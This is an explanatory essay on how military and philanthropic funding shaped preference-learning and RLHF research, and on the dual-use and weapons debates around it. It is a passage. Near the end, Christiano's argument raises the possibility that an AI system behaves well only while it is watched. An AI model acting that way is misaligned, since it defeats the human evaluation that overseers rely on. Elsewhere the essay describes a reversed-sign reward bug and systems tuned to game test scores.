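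Alternatively, the funder may have selected a laboratory that already worked on comparisons. In that case, the laboratory should have published similar papers before the award, and the money should mostly have bought more of that work or made it happen sooner. Selection can change what a field studies even if no researcher changes their questions. For example, if two of ten equally large laboratories study comparisons and a funder doubles the size of both, the share of the field's work on comparisons rises from 20% to 33%.

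Alternatively, the laboratory may have kept its existing research plans and changed only how its proposals described them. One sign would be a single project with a different stated purpose for each funder, such as helping soldiers to trust robots in one grant application and keeping advanced AI under control in another.

Readers can't tell from a paper's funding acknowledgment which of these explanations is true, and more than one may be. The researchers' publications from before the award are usually the best clue.

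### What the walking robot changed

Abbeel and Ng published their reward-learning method a year before DARPA's Learning Locomotion programme began, and DARPA did not require the robots to learn from people. The programme therefore did not create Stanford's interest in reward learning. DARPA seems to have selected a group that was already working on it.

DARPA's LittleDog programme gave the Stanford team a new problem. Nobody could demonstrate a full crossing of rough terrain with the robot, so Kolter and colleagues worked out how to learn from a rough path and a few corrected footsteps. They probably would not have reached that question at that time without LittleDog. Among the reward-learning projects DARPA funded, this is the clearest case of a funder changing the research question.

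DARPA's test conditions also gave the team little reason to work on perception or on learning which gait to use. When a test makes a question no longer worth answering, the published papers contain almost no evidence of that influence.

At Carnegie Mellon, the same DARPA programme helped fund maximum margin planning, which Ratliff and colleagues tested on driving routes. If DARPA had steered the work closely, the paper would probably have included experiments on walking. The group may have relabelled research it would have done anyway to fit the programme, but the method also suited walking, so DARPA may still have got something useful from it.

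### Berkeley before and after the grants

Open Philanthropy based its case for the Berkeley centre's founding grant heavily on what Stuart Russell already cared about. It practically described the grant as a choice to fund a researcher who already shared its priorities. Russell's work on inverse reinforcement learning, including the cooperative version, also came before the grant.

The 2017 gifts to Anca Dragan and Sergey Levine are more likely to have changed research questions, because Open Philanthropy hoped to bring leading researchers into AI safety. Dragan needed little persuading, since she had already worked on cooperative inverse reinforcement learning and the off-switch game. Levine was better known for reinforcement learning, so studying misspecified objectives may have been a bigger change for him. Testing this would require comparing his papers from before and after 2017 with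 those of similar researchers who received no such funding.

The Future of Life Institute's first round of grants could provide a fairer test, because the institute turned down most applicants. If most of those rejected did their proposed research anyway, the institute mainly selected work that would have happened without its grants, but if most dropped it, the money mattered a great deal. The comparison would be complicated by winners who relabelled existing work to fit the grants, as Open Philanthropy suspected some had.

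### One group, two kinds of money

Papers by the same Berkeley researchers differ little depending on who paid for them, which suggests that military and philanthropic funders did not pull the research in different directions. "The Off-Switch Game" lists philanthropic but no military funders, while "Inverse Reward Design" lists both. Each paper is about a robot that is unsure whether it has the right objective.

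A DARPA programme on scientific discovery helped fund cooperative inverse reinforcement learning. The researchers may have relabelled their work to fit the programme, or their contract may have given them a lot of freedom.

Military funding changed the setting of the research more than the questions. Bhat and Shi, funded by the Air Force, asked whether a robot should adopt a person's priorities, much as the Berkeley researchers had. Their scenario involved soldiers searching for gunmen, whereas Fisac and colleagues, who had both military and philanthropic funding, set theirs in a kitchen. These are only a handful of papers, and several share authors whose reputations may have earned them unusual freedom.

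### How the funders' terms compare

The table separates DARPA's programmes from grants by the service research offices. In the known cases, these offices had much less say than DARPA in how researchers worked. "Unconfirmed" means the same as in the earlier tables.

| | DARPA programmes | Service research offices | Safety-motivated philanthropy |
|---|---|---|---|
| Who sets the problem | Programme managers, though office-wide calls leave more to researchers | Officials list topics, and researchers propose projects within them | Mostly researchers, within the funder's broad aims |
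| Length | Several years, often in phases | Unconfirmed | Usually three to five years |
| Size | $150 million for CALO; unconfirmed for the walking and driving robots | Unconfirmed | From about $60,000 a year for some 2015 projects to $2.39 million a year for the Berkeley centre |
| Tests | Shared tests on identical robots in the walking and driving programmes | No shared tests in the known cases | No technical tests; staff forecasts for the Berkeley centre |
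| Freedom to change topic | Task fixed, method open | Unconfirmed | High for Levine and Dragan |
| What counts as success | Working machines that pass set thresholds | New knowledge relevant to defence | Technical progress and more people working on AI safety |

The last row makes the funders look more different than they are, because the Pentagon also helps build research fields. Widder and colleagues quote a 2024 call for the Vannevar Bush Faculty Fellowship, a Pentagon award for basic research, in which officials hoped to train students "for the defense workforce" and form long-term relationships with university researchers. They also report that Carnegie Mellon gets 42% of its research funding from the Department of Defense. A university that depends so heavily on one funder may hire people in the areas the funder favors. It would then look as if the funder had only selected researchers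 who already worked in those areas, even though it had influenced who was hired.

### Who influences the Pentagon's calls?

To study how the Pentagon describes the research it wants, Widder and colleagues downloaded 46,175 calls for proposals from the US government's grants website. Of the 9,292 from the Department of Defense, they kept the 7,187 in PDF format. They used software to group calls with nearly identical titles, so they could follow a programme from year to year, and to sort passages into 40 topics by the words in them. They concentrated their close reading on three recurring basic-research programmes and on DARPA calls about AI.

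One study describes the relationship between the Pentagon and universities as "mutual enlistment". Researchers present their work as meeting military needs to improve their chances of funding, while officials describe those needs in terms of whatever techniques researchers find promising. In 2011, officials wanted work on deception and were open to many approaches. By 2017 they were naming deep learning, and one 2024 topic dealt entirely with generative adversarial networks, in which one neural network learns to produce realistic data by trying to fool another. Each technique appeared in funding calls shortly after it became prominent in universities. In a social science programme, officials changed the phrase "belief formation" to "belief propagation", the name of a then-popular algorithm.

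A match between a funding call and a paper is hard to interpret, because officials may have steered the researchers or may have written the call after reading the researchers' earlier papers.

Widder and colleagues also found a pattern they call "one small problem", in which officials praise a method, point out a weakness that matters to the military, and ask for research to fix it. In 2021, officials credited reinforcement learning with "dramatic success" at games such as chess and Go, but doubted that it would work on practical problems. DARPA's plans for analysing video changed in a similar way, from a camera that could interpret a scene by itself in 2010 to software that learned by working with a human analyst in 2022.

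Academics often introduce their own papers in the same way, so the pattern alone is not evidence of steering. The pattern matters when officials pick a problem that researchers would otherwise have ignored. In 2011, officials complained that game theory describes "emotionless geniuses" better than it describes ordinary people with emotions. Four years later, Owain Evans won philanthropic funding to address a very similar flaw in inverse reinforcement learning. Anyone who tries to model human choices runs into this problem sooner or later, so neither funder had to suggest it.

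Widder and colleagues present their analysis as indicative rather than as a count of how often these patterns occur. They also studied funding calls rather than awards, and the two can differ sharply. In 2017 and 2018, officials criticised deep learning for its "crippling fragility", and some calls ruled it out altogether. Yet military money had already helped pay for TRPO, and Army researchers published Deep TAMER in 2017, both of which used neural networks. Sireesh Gururaja, a member of the team, criticises military funding but acknowledges it for some of his other work.

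### Paying for progress on a test

Gururaja, Bertsch and colleagues also studied how language research changed, interviewing 26 researchers for about an hour each for *To Build Our Future, We Must Know Our Past* (2023). Senior academics remembered a time of "patient money", when DARPA did not demand specific results and people judged a system by whether it did something no machine had done before. One interviewee said this changed under Anthony Tether, who became DARPA's director in 2001 and wanted to see measurements every year. DARPA's programmes for off-road driving and walking, which began in 2004 and 2005, fit that account.

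The interviewees disagreed about whether the change had helped. Some missed the earlier willingness to take risks and said that funders had neglected ideas that did not score well immediately, including neural networks until about 2011. Others thought that common tests brought researchers together and exposed methods that were elegant but did not work. DARPA deliberately set an easy standard for its off-road driving tests, which shows that testing need not discourage risk-taking.

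If the critics are right, DARPA had more influence on which methods researchers kept using than on which problems they studied. That could still have set back preference learning, because the reward models in RLHF are neural networks.

The interviewees were recalling events from two decades ago, and DARPA was not the only possible cause. Language researchers had been competing on a shared collection of annotated sentences, the Penn Treebank, since the 1990s. Some interviewees thought tests became necessary because the field had grown too large for everyone to know and trust each other. Widder also contributed to this study, so it and the research on Pentagon calls are not fully independent evidence.

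### The price of a new topic

The economist Kyle Myers has used data from the US National Institutes of Health (NIH) to measure how much it costs to move scientists between topics. His *The Direction of Biomedical Science* (2016) explains that officials influence what university scientists study by changing their incentives, and rarely assign them a subject. At the NIH, officials can do this with requests for applications, which set aside money for particular subjects. Scientists can instead enter open competitions with their own ideas.

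Myers (2020), in *The Elasticity of Science*, examined how scientists responded to these requests. He compared the text of each request with a scientist's earlier papers, using an existing formula for the similarity of two documents $a$ and $b$:

$$\text{Sim}(a,b) = \sum_j w_{j,a}\, w_{j,b}, \qquad w_{j,x} = \frac{\lambda_{j,x}}{\sqrt{f_j}}$$

Here $f_j$ is how common topic $j$ is across all documents, and $\lambda_{j,x}$ reflects how often it comes up in document $x$. A topic that documents $a$ and $b$ share adds $\lambda_{j,a}\lambda_{j,b}/f_j$ to the total, so rare topics count for more. If "inverse reinforcement learning" were 100 times rarer than "robot", sharing it would add 100 times as much, provided both terms came up equally often in the two documents.

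Myers then estimated how similarity and money affected a scientist's decision to apply. He allowed for competition, since more funding can attract more rivals, which makes it worth less to each applicant. He also counted unsuccessful applications. A study based only on publications would miss scientists who tried to change direction but failed to get funding.

Similarity mattered much more than money. According to the American Economic Association's *Nudging science in new directions* (2020), a summary of the study, being in the top 1% for similarity had about 100 times the effect of being at the 80th percentile. Marginal Revolution's *The elasticity of science* (2018), which reproduces the abstract of an earlier version, reports that changing a scientist's direction by one standard deviation took four times as much money, or an extra $1 million a year.

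One standard deviation is a small move. Myers illustrates it in an online appendix with a team that has just tested a Zika vaccine in monkeys. If the team could next test either a dengue vaccine in monkeys or a DNA vaccine against a monkey relative of HIV, those two options would differ by roughly one standard deviation, though most people would call both vaccine research.

Myers found that the scientists who pursued these targeted grants tended to be more productive, which could more than make up for the extra cost.

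Myers's estimate of the price of switching topics probably does not carry over exactly to robotics. NIH staff told Myers that they often used requests to fill gaps in what they funded. Scientists may have had good reasons to avoid those subjects, which could make the estimate higher than the price in a typical field. Biologists also use individual instruments that cost over $100,000, while a researcher moving into reward learning may need only a simulator. DARPA reduced the cost of switching further by giving each of its teams a robot.

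If quadrupling a grant adds $1 million a year, the original grant was about $333,000 a year. Levine and Dragan together received slightly more than that, and many of the 2015 projects received about $60,000. Philanthropic grants of that size seem more likely to have supported people who were already interested than to have drawn established professors away from other subjects.

If philanthropists wanted to steer research, funding doctoral students was probably the cheapest way to do it, because students have little past work to leave behind.

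### Did philanthropists narrow AI safety?

Some critics think that safety-motivated philanthropy steered research by changing what people mean by AI safety. In December 2022, the computer scientist Timnit Gebru made a strong version of this argument in *Effective Altruism Is Pushing a Dangerous Brand of ‘AI Safety’*, writing that effective altruism was driving the research agenda in AI and creating a race to build harmful systems.

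Seth Lazar and Alondra Nelson were more concerned with what the agenda left out. In *AI safety on whose terms?* (2023), they argued that only a "sociotechnical" approach, which studies the technology together with the society around it, could limit the dangers of advanced AI. Besides asking how many comparisons a cleaning robot needs, a researcher taking this approach might ask whose comparisons count and what happens to the workers the robot replaces.

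In *Field building and the epistemic culture of AI safety* (2024), Shazeda Ahmed and colleagues describe how web forums, career advice, forecasts, research papers and prize competitions sustain the AI safety community. They argue that the community's moral beliefs and claims to knowledge support each other. Ahmed said in *Episode 101* of the podcast Overthink that the community was fairly small in 2022 but very well funded by philanthropies and technology billionaires. She also mentioned National Science Foundation grants of about $20 million, probably meaning Safe Learning-Enabled Systems, the programme that Open Philanthropy co-funded.

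Interviews with people in and around effective altruism partly support this picture. In *Effective altruism, technoscience and the making of philanthropic value*, Taillandier, Stephens and Vanderslott (2025) report that the movement's organisations saw a lack of academic expertise as their main problem in AI safety, and that Open Philanthropy chose grants partly to build that expertise. But one graduate student said that moral arguments about future people had persuaded him to work on the subject. A computer science professor had avoided it, partly for fear of losing the funding that supported students. Worries about ordinary funding were therefore discouraging some people from AI safety while philanthropists tried to attract them.

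Taillandier and colleagues say that Open Philanthropy had given the Berkeley centre $211 million by 2023. This figure is probably a mistake, because it is more than 12 times the total listed in the wiki entry on the centre for grants up to June 2022.

One reply to the critics is that AI safety is much broader than its public image. *AI Safety for Everyone* (Gyevnar and Kasirzadeh, 2025) reviewed 383 papers, most of them peer-reviewed, and found that the largest group dealt with noisy or unusual data. It also counted inverse reinforcement learning and RLHF as ways to keep systems under control. However, its search included terms such as "robust", which would bring in ordinary engineering papers, and left out the online forums where much of the philanthropically funded community works. The review shows that plenty of other safety research exists, but not that philanthropists left the field's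 priorities unchanged. Gyevnar and Kasirzadeh also worry that public discussion has become too focused on human extinction.

*What Is AI Safety?* (2025) also says that some researchers and organisations tend to limit the field to catastrophes caused by future systems. Mike Solana of the investment firm Founders Fund objected to a broader definition, complaining in Semafor's *The risks of expanding the definition of ‘AI safety’* that people were confusing risks to civilisation with diversity in AI-generated pictures.

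There is good evidence that research on AI safety and AI ethics has split into separate groups, with ethics researchers concentrating on present harms such as discrimination. In *Mind the Gap! Pathways Towards Unifying AI Safety and Ethics Research*, Roytburg and Miller (2025) analysed 6,442 conference papers from 2020 to 2025 and found that 83.1% of collaborations stayed within one group. This is consistent with different funders having built different communities, but differences in training and outlook could have the same effect. Safety research had not crowded out ethics, at least at these conferences, since 2,874 papers were purely on safety and 2,959 purely on ethics.

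Another criticism is that talk of extinction distracts from present harms. *Examining Popular Arguments Against AI Existential Risk* (2025) replies that critics have to show that it does. Technology companies would probably seek influence over policy anyway, and warnings about larger risks can strengthen the case for regulation now.

Open Philanthropy has also paid people to challenge its views. Its contest on when transformative AI might arrive and how dangerous it might be offered first prizes of $50,000 and drew 135 entries (Schukraft, 2023). This suggests that it did not reward only agreement. But Open Philanthropy still chose the questions, and Ahmed and colleagues list prize competitions among the practices that sustain the community.

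The argument that funders narrowed the research questions is weaker for preference learning in robotics than for AI safety in general. A robot that misreads its owner's wishes is a problem even for people who don't worry about human extinction, and military agencies were already paying for research on it. Philanthropists may have had more influence when they turned from robots to language models.

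### Or did the companies do it?

Companies could explain the move to language models just as well. OpenAI and DeepMind paid for the 2017 work on comparisons, and OpenAI then applied the method to language. Once people had seen what ChatGPT could do, academics and philanthropists both had reasons to study such models. If companies led the change, universities without safety money should have moved towards language models too. Many did, and several interviewees in the study of language research complained that everyone had converged on the same approach.

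Convenient software may also have influenced the research questions. Gururaja and colleagues describe a "software lottery", in which researchers favour methods that existing software makes easy. In robotics, MuJoCo made simulated walking easier to study, regardless of a grant's stated purpose.

Companies also control access to their best models and decide what their employees may publish. In Transformer's *The perils of AI safety’s insularity*, a former OpenAI employee says the company's review process "definitely shapes what projects people are even willing to take on". Jacob Hilton, who worked there from 2018 to 2023, remembers more freedom from commercial pressure but suspects that such freedom has become harder to find. The article also says Coefficient Giving has put more than $205 million into work on "navigating transformative AI" since January 2024. Coefficient Giving is Transformer's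 main funder, so the publication has a stake in the subject.

Philanthropists may also choose topics in response to companies. *Mapping Technical Safety Research at AI Companies* (2024) examines which kinds of safety research companies are likely to do, and suggests that funders consider which institutions are best placed to do each kind. A funder that followed this advice would leave some subjects to companies and support others at universities, even if it cared about the same risks as the companies.

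Corporate and philanthropic money are not entirely separate. Musk and Moskovitz made their fortunes in technology before they funded AI safety research. *Resisting AI and the Consolidation of Power* (Hendrix, 2024) quotes Jenna Burrell and Jacob Metcalf, who argue that the wealth and ideology of "a small cohort of industrialists" limit what computer scientists can say in mainstream publications. That criticism applies to both company laboratories and the philanthropists' grants.

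Corporate funding explains much less about the earlier robotics research. When researchers were correcting LittleDog's footsteps and rating games of Tetris, no company was selling a product trained on human preferences. The military had more opportunity to steer the field in those years, but it mostly funded people who had already identified the research problem.

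## Is preference learning dual-use, and how have researchers and funders responded?

Preference learning is dual-use, because the same software can learn the priorities of a nurse or a gunner. Researchers have argued about military use, and some roboticists have refused Pentagon money while others have defended taking it. Researchers have also argued about whether work meant to make AI safer has mostly made it more capable and profitable.

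### A reward function with the sign reversed

Nothing in the mathematics of preference comparisons tests whether a preference is a good one. Suppose a prankster watches clips of the table-cleaning arm and always picks the messier table, so that every answer is the reverse of the owner's. If the reward function $R$ fitted the owner's answers, $-R$ fits the prankster's exactly as well, because

$$\frac{e^{-R_2}}{e^{-R_1} + e^{-R_2}} = \frac{e^{R_1}}{e^{R_1} + e^{R_2}}$$

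If the owner's reward function gives two clips totals of 2 and 1, the predicted chance that a person prefers the first is 73%. Reversing the signs gives the second clip that 73% chance. The training penalty is the same in both cases, so training doesn't favor either set of preferences. Abbeel and Ng had already shown this for learning from demonstrations, with a "Nasty" driver that learned to hit other cars.

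While Ziegler and colleagues at OpenAI were training GPT-2 on human choices, a change to their code accidentally reversed the sign of the reward. This would normally have produced gibberish, but the same bug also affected the penalty for drifting away from the original model, so the text stayed fluent. The people judging the text had been told to mark down sexually explicit writing, so the model learned to write little else. The researchers were asleep during training and found the problem only after it had finished.

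Still, preference learning is not a weapons technology in the way that missile guidance is. It supplies no sensors or explosives, and an engineer can specify a goal like "hit the target" without it. It helps when a goal involves trade-offs that people recognise but struggle to write down, such as how much time a vehicle should lose to stay out of sight. Ratliff and colleagues came close to this case in 2006, when their planner learned from one example route to keep to the trees.

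### Does basic research count as weapons work?

Many researchers who take military money regard basic research as morally different from weapons work. They argue that nobody knows at the time how the research will be used, that the published results are as available to hospitals as to armies, and that many other people make their own decisions before the research contributes to any weapon. On this view, the people who arm a robot are responsible for the weapon, not a professor who proved a theorem about feature counts.

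Widder and colleagues reply that the distinction gives researchers "moral wiggle room". They add that even if basic research is innocent, it is a small part of what the Pentagon buys. In 2022, basic and applied research together received less than 10% of the Pentagon's research and development money, and basic research received about a third as much as applied.

In *The implicated scientist*, Volokhova and Hernandez-Garcia (2026) borrow the idea of an "implicated subject", someone who contributes to or benefits from a harmful system without controlling it. They argue that even a military grant for basic research brings universities and armed forces closer together, which helps ideas and trained people move between them.

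Open publication complicates both positions. If anyone can use a published method, refusing military money does not keep it from the military. Army researchers built on TAMER, but they could as easily have built on the 2017 paper on comparisons, which names no military sponsor. Funding sources therefore matter less for what an army can do with preference learning than for which projects a researcher is willing to join.

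It may also affect what researchers study next. Rohde (2026), in *What happens when universities partner with weapons labs?*, expects a computing facility shared by the University of Michigan and Los Alamos, the nuclear weapons laboratory, to draw researchers and students towards questions useful for maintaining nuclear weapons and away from non-military science. This is a forecast about one facility, and nuclear weapons work is much further from ordinary university research than teaching a robot to walk is.

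### Refusing the money

Benjamin Kuipers, who has worked on AI and robotics for about 50 years, decided early in his career never to take military funding. He had been a conscientious objector during the Vietnam War and became a Quaker in 1975, according to Mackenzie's *A Focus on Trust*. As a graduate student at MIT, he designed a "cognitive map", which lets a robot represent the space it moves through using only its sensor readings. DARPA paid for a postdoctoral year, but Kuipers then realised that the only agencies likely to fund him further wanted the technology for cruise missiles.

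Kuipers refuses military funding even for harmless projects. He told Trinity News, a student newspaper in Dublin, that some military-funded research is virtuous, but that "a testimony has to be clear and visible to be useful". A professor who accepts a Navy grant for artificial limbs but turns down one for missiles has to explain the difference every time, and few people will be listening. Refusing all military grants is meant to send a message, so the argument holds even when a particular grant would do no harm, provided that people notice the refusal.

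Kuipers went on to supervise 32 doctoral students at the University of Texas and five more at Michigan, so refusing military funding did not end his career. It is hard to tell from his case how refusal usually affects a career, since magazines are less likely to profile researchers who refused and had to leave the field.

Illah Nourbakhsh forbids military funding in the laboratory he founded at Carnegie Mellon, the CREATE Lab, which designs robots and other tools for community use. PublicSource's *Whose drone is this?* (2018) discloses that the Heinz Endowments, a group of Pittsburgh foundations, fund both the laboratory and PublicSource. Nourbakhsh accepts that many colleagues cannot do the same because they have to find their own research money. He told PublicSource in 2024 that he does not want the university to write rules on defence funding. He would rather teach students to judge for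 themselves, which he has done in an ethics class for 30 years.

Volokhova and Hernandez-Garcia make a similar allowance for junior researchers and foreign students, who risk more by protesting. They recommend civilian government grants and "trustworthy philanthropic foundations" as alternatives to military money. They suggest that people who can't avoid military money examine how their work serves military aims and look for ways to sabotage those aims collectively, which goes well beyond Kuipers's approach of declining the grant.

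### The case for accepting it

Emelia Probasco, a veteran and a fellow at Georgetown University's Center for Security and Emerging Technology, told PublicSource that defence money for universities often goes to work far removed from weapons, such as health care and cybersecurity. Some of Carnegie Mellon's awards are for medical work, including about $5.4 million for research on robots that could treat wounded soldiers on the battlefield and $8.6 million for portable lung support. But the university also has more than $13 million for threat-recognition tools that could improve a soldier's "lethality and survivability".

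Probasco also doubts that the world would be better if universities withdrew from defence research, and thinks it might be much worse. Peter Kerwin, a Carnegie Mellon spokesperson, said defence projects let the university take part in "important conversations about ethics and moral decision-making".

Some people who work on AI alignment also argue that the Pentagon will buy AI whether or not they help, so if the researchers who worry most about safety stay away, less careful people will do the work. This argument has some force for preference learning in particular, because a military robot that misreads its orders endangers everyone nearby, including people its commander wanted to spare.

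But the same reasoning would justify helping with almost any weapon that somebody else was going to build anyway. It also assumes that safety-minded researchers change what the military deploys, and there is very little evidence for or against this. A better learned reward function could keep a drone away from a hospital, but it could also make the drone reliable enough that a commander uses it more often.

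### Was Crusher a weapon?

Carnegie Mellon says it does not conduct weapons research. Whether that is true depends on how one classifies machines like Crusher, the DARPA-sponsored off-road vehicle that learned terrain costs from example routes. Widder and colleagues report that, during a debate about military funding, the School of Computer Science distinguished weapons research from "non-weapons R&D" and counted Crusher as the latter because the university had not built any weapons onto it.

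Carnegie Mellon University's formal policy deals with secrecy. It defines restricted research as classified work, plus any project that has to delay publication by more than six months. The university considers this research inappropriate in its ordinary departments but allows it in "semi-autonomous units". The policy names two of these, the Mellon Institute and the Software Engineering Institute, and PublicSource's 2018 article also lists the National Robotics Engineering Center, which built Crusher.

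Two students who met the vice provost for research that year concluded that his office checks where classified research happens, but not whether it is moral. If they were right, a weapons project could satisfy the policy by publishing promptly or by using a permitted building.

Critics think the university defines non-weapons work far too generously, and the engineers' own publicity supports them. The National Robotics Engineering Center's 2006 brochure, *Crusher*, calls the machine an "unmanned ground combat vehicle" and says such vehicles will "enable new war-fighting capabilities" while putting fewer soldiers in danger. Crusher could carry 8,000 pounds of payload and armour, and an 18-foot mast allowed "covert surveillance". The brochure lists no gun. Such a vehicle could bring water to troops or carry out the wounded, but the learned terrain costs would work equally well if an army mounted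 a gun on it.

Gladiator, another of the centre's vehicles, is a harder case for the university. According to Carnegie Mellon University's *Carnegie Mellon, BAE Systems Hold First Public Demonstration of Unmanned Ground Vehicle*, the university supplied the robotics technology and overall design under a $26.4 million contract shared with the arms company BAE Systems. Pollak (2017), in *Killer Robots Cast Long Shadows Over Academe*, reports that Gladiator carries machine guns and smoke grenade launchers. If a partner company mounted the guns, the reasoning used for Crusher would make Gladiator non-weapons work too. It is unconfirmed whether the university ever classed it that way.

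Pollak, then a doctoral student in rhetoric at Carnegie Mellon, objected more broadly that robots make it easier for officials and citizens to detach themselves from the deaths that wars cause. This objection applies to an unarmed scout robot almost as much as to an armed one, so it implies that few, if any, military robots are harmless.

In 2018, scientists outside the South Korean university KAIST called for a boycott after it began working on military AI with the arms maker Hanwha Systems. KAIST then said publicly that it had no plans to develop lethal autonomous weapons. *Conflicted intelligence* (Beck, Beenes and Kayser, 2020), written for the Dutch peace organisation PAX, presents this as proof that scientists can help prevent such weapons, though the case shows only that they can obtain a promise. PAX does not oppose all military collaboration, and gives navigation and refuelling as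 less controversial examples, but it wants universities to publish which military work they will not do.

Subrata Ghoshroy, an MIT researcher, told PublicSource in 2018 that many German universities have policies for scrutinising defence research, and that German universities also have less military money to lose.

The editors of The Nation described several newer Pentagon partnerships and found no serious campus debate about any of them. One was a robotics centre that the Army set up with the University of Texas at Austin, where Knox and Stone had developed TAMER. In 2026, Carnegie Mellon University's *Building Mission-ready Technology and Talent* promoted the university's AI and robotics research as a way to meet national security needs.

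### Stuart Russell's campaign

Stuart Russell has campaigned against autonomous weapons since at least 2015, and DARPA has helped pay for his research. In *Take a stand on AI weapons*, a comment published in *Nature* in May 2015, he cited two DARPA programmes as signs of what was coming. One was for small aircraft that could fly fast inside buildings, and the other was for teams of drones that could carry out every step of a strike even when jamming cut them off from their commander. A year later, DARPA was among the sponsors of his work on cooperative inverse reinforcement learning.

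This is consistent if Russell objects to a kind of weapon rather than to a funder. The Future of Life Institute's open letter of July 2015, which he signed, called for a ban on offensive autonomous weapons "beyond meaningful human control". It also said that AI could make battlefields safer for people without creating new tools for killing. Someone who holds both views can accept DARPA funding for a robot that defers to people, though by Kuipers's standard doing so sends a rather muddled message. This explanation rests on the letter, because what Russell has said about his own DARPA funding is unconfirmed.

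The Future of Life Institute published the letter within weeks of choosing its first grants for AI safety research, so it was campaigning against some military uses of AI while funding people who also had military sponsors. That December, *Pentagon Seeks $12-$15 Billion for AI Weapons Research*, by the institute's Conn (2015), compared the Pentagon's request with the $1 billion promised to OpenAI. The headline overstates the gap. According to the Reuters report that Conn quotes, the money was for "war gaming, experimentation and the demonstration of new technologies", so AI weapons would have received only part of it.

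### Copying a medic's judgment

In 2022 DARPA announced In the Moment, a research programme on software that makes decisions the way a chosen person would. It focuses on medical triage, which means deciding whom to treat first when there are too few medics or supplies for everyone. Because experienced medics disagree about hard cases, there are no agreed correct answers to test the software against. DARPA proposed to test instead whether medics would trust the software enough to let it make the decision.

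The programme's first manager was Matt Turek, who said in CSIS's *The DARPA Perspective on AI and Autonomy at the DOD* that he had earlier spent about ten years at a small company where agencies like DARPA funded much of the work. DARPA divided the programme into four parts:

1. Some teams identify and measure the attributes that distinguish one decision-maker from another, such as willingness to take risks.
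2. Others build software that can match a particular person's attributes, with a score for how close the match is.
3. Evaluators show decisions to triage professionals without revealing whether they came from a person, a matched program or an unmatched one, and ask which decision-maker they would delegate to.
4. Specialists in law, ethics and policy advise on how the military might use the results.

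Suppose a helicopter has one seat left, and the casualty with the better chance of survival caused the crash. A medic who cares only about saving lives would give that person the seat, but a medic who thinks blame should count may not. Software matched to either medic would make that medic's choice and get a high alignment score. DARPA has in effect turned this technical worry about preference learning into a design goal, with the military deciding whose preferences to copy.

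In an early study, *Language Models are Alignable Decision-Makers*, Hu, Ray and colleagues (2024) wrote 62 triage scenarios covering six attributes, including fairness and moral desert (whether a casualty deserves help). They then told open language models, such as Llama 2 and Mistral, which attribute to favour. These instructions could shift the models' choices towards that attribute, and combining several answers to each question improved the results.

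This shows that a language model can follow a description of someone's values when choosing between written options, but not that the description fits a real medic or that the choices would still be sound in an emergency with incomplete information. The models also received instructions instead of learning from comparisons or demonstrations, so the study is related to reward learning but isn't an example of it.

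DARPA expected In the Moment to last about three and a half years. Contractors began work in 2023, so the planned end is around late 2026 or early 2027. It is unconfirmed whether the programme has kept to that schedule or whether its software has been used outside experiments.

### A test of military ethics

DARPA's ASIMOV programme is about weapons as well as medicine. The name stands for Autonomy Standards and Ideals with Military Operational Values, and refers to the science fiction writer Isaac Asimov, whose stories feature three laws for robots. DARPA wants benchmarks for how ethically difficult a military situation is and how ready an autonomous system is to handle it. An enemy tank alone in a desert would be an easy case. The same tank beside a school would be harder, and harder still if children might be in the school.

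DARPA's budget request included $5 million for ASIMOV in 2024 and $22 million for 2025, according to The New Republic. In December 2024 DARPA named seven contractors, including the arms makers Lockheed Martin, RTX and Saab. The University of New South Wales leads another team, with help from psychologists, engineers and others at Arizona State University. The name of its project, "Adversarial Generative Ethics for Autonomous Weapon Systems", suggests software that generates difficult scenarios to find where a weapon fails. Deane-Peter Baker, who leads the team, said in ASU News' *ASU researchers awarded DARPA contract to develop framework for measuring ethical readiness* (2025) that earlier international debate had stayed "at a level of generality", but this project would evaluate particular systems.

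A standard test could stop an army from fielding a weapon that fails obvious cases. But such a test needs agreed answers, or at least agreed scores, and In the Moment started from the observation that experts disagree about hard cases. Engineers will also tune a system to the score once that score determines whether it goes into service, a problem throughout reward learning. A weapon could then do well on the test scenarios but badly in a situation nobody imagined.

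Peter Asaro, a philosopher who helps lead the International Committee for Robot Arms Control, has doubted for years that a machine can learn this sort of judgment. In 2016, when the Navy was already exploring ways to teach robots how to behave, he told Stars and Stripes that "looking at a bunch of different examples" might not teach a robot what it needs to know before taking a life. He also asked who would be responsible if it followed its programming and did wrong. Supporters of military robots reply that people make terrible mistakes in combat too, and that machines should in principle make fewer, an argument that Scientific American's *Should Scientists and Engineers Resist Taking Military Money?* also records. Better examples might resolve Asaro's doubt about what a robot can learn, but they would not settle who is responsible for what it does.

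DARPA planned ASIMOV as a two-year effort, which would end around the end of 2026. It is unconfirmed whether the program has produced a benchmark that military testers use.

### Did safety research speed up the race?

The dispute over whether RLHF speeds up AI capabilities is mostly among people who fear advanced AI. Critics say RLHF turned language models into commercial products, which attracted the money that pays for more powerful systems. If they are right, safety-motivated funders bear more responsibility for this than DARPA does, because Open Philanthropy supported OpenAI early in the method's development.

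Paul Christiano, who led the 2017 work on comparisons, defended it in *Thoughts on the impact of RLHF research* (2023). He argued that the simplest plausible way to align an AI system is for people to evaluate what it does and train it on those evaluations. Simple versions may well fail with very capable systems, because people can't evaluate everything and a system might behave well only while it is being watched. But researchers needed a working version before they could study those failures or try improvements, such as using AI to help people judge.

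Christiano then argued that the harm was small. When he wrote, he thought RLHF mattered little to companies' revenue, because training a model to imitate good answers worked nearly as well. He expected RLHF to matter more as models improved, but thought other people would have developed it by then anyway. He also thought that holding the method back would have let people underestimate what language models could do, and that progress would have been faster and more abrupt once they found out. He did not defend all RLHF research, and warned against treating progress on RLHF as progress on alignment.

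ChatGPT is the best evidence for the critics. OpenAI released it, trained with RLHF, in November 2022, and UBS analysts estimated that it had 100 million monthly users by January. GPT-3, available since 2020, had caused far less excitement. Also in January, Microsoft announced a further multibillion-dollar investment in OpenAI. In OpenAI's earlier summarization experiments, a small model trained with RLHF outperformed a much larger one trained by imitation, which also suggests that imitation was a weaker substitute than Christiano implied.

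A few months after Christiano's essay, *LIMA* (Zhou, Liu and colleagues, 2023) provided some good evidence for his side. It describes a language model trained on just 1,000 carefully chosen examples, without RLHF. In 65% of cases, people judged the model's answers at least as good as those of an OpenAI model trained with human feedback. Against GPT-4, the figure was 43%. This suggests that a chatbot trained by imitation could have been good enough to impress the public. ChatGPT was also free and easy to talk to, unlike GPT-3, and no one can test how many users it would have attracted with a different training method.

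The claim that others would have developed RLHF anyway is hard to assess. DeepMind and Anthropic both had chatbots trained this way by 2022, but these were not independent discoveries, since DeepMind had worked on the 2017 paper and Dario Amodei, one of that paper's researchers, later co-founded Anthropic. On the other hand, Akrour, Wilson and their colleagues had published the main components of the method by 2012, and a company with a language model that was fluent but hard to control would have had a strong reason to look for them.

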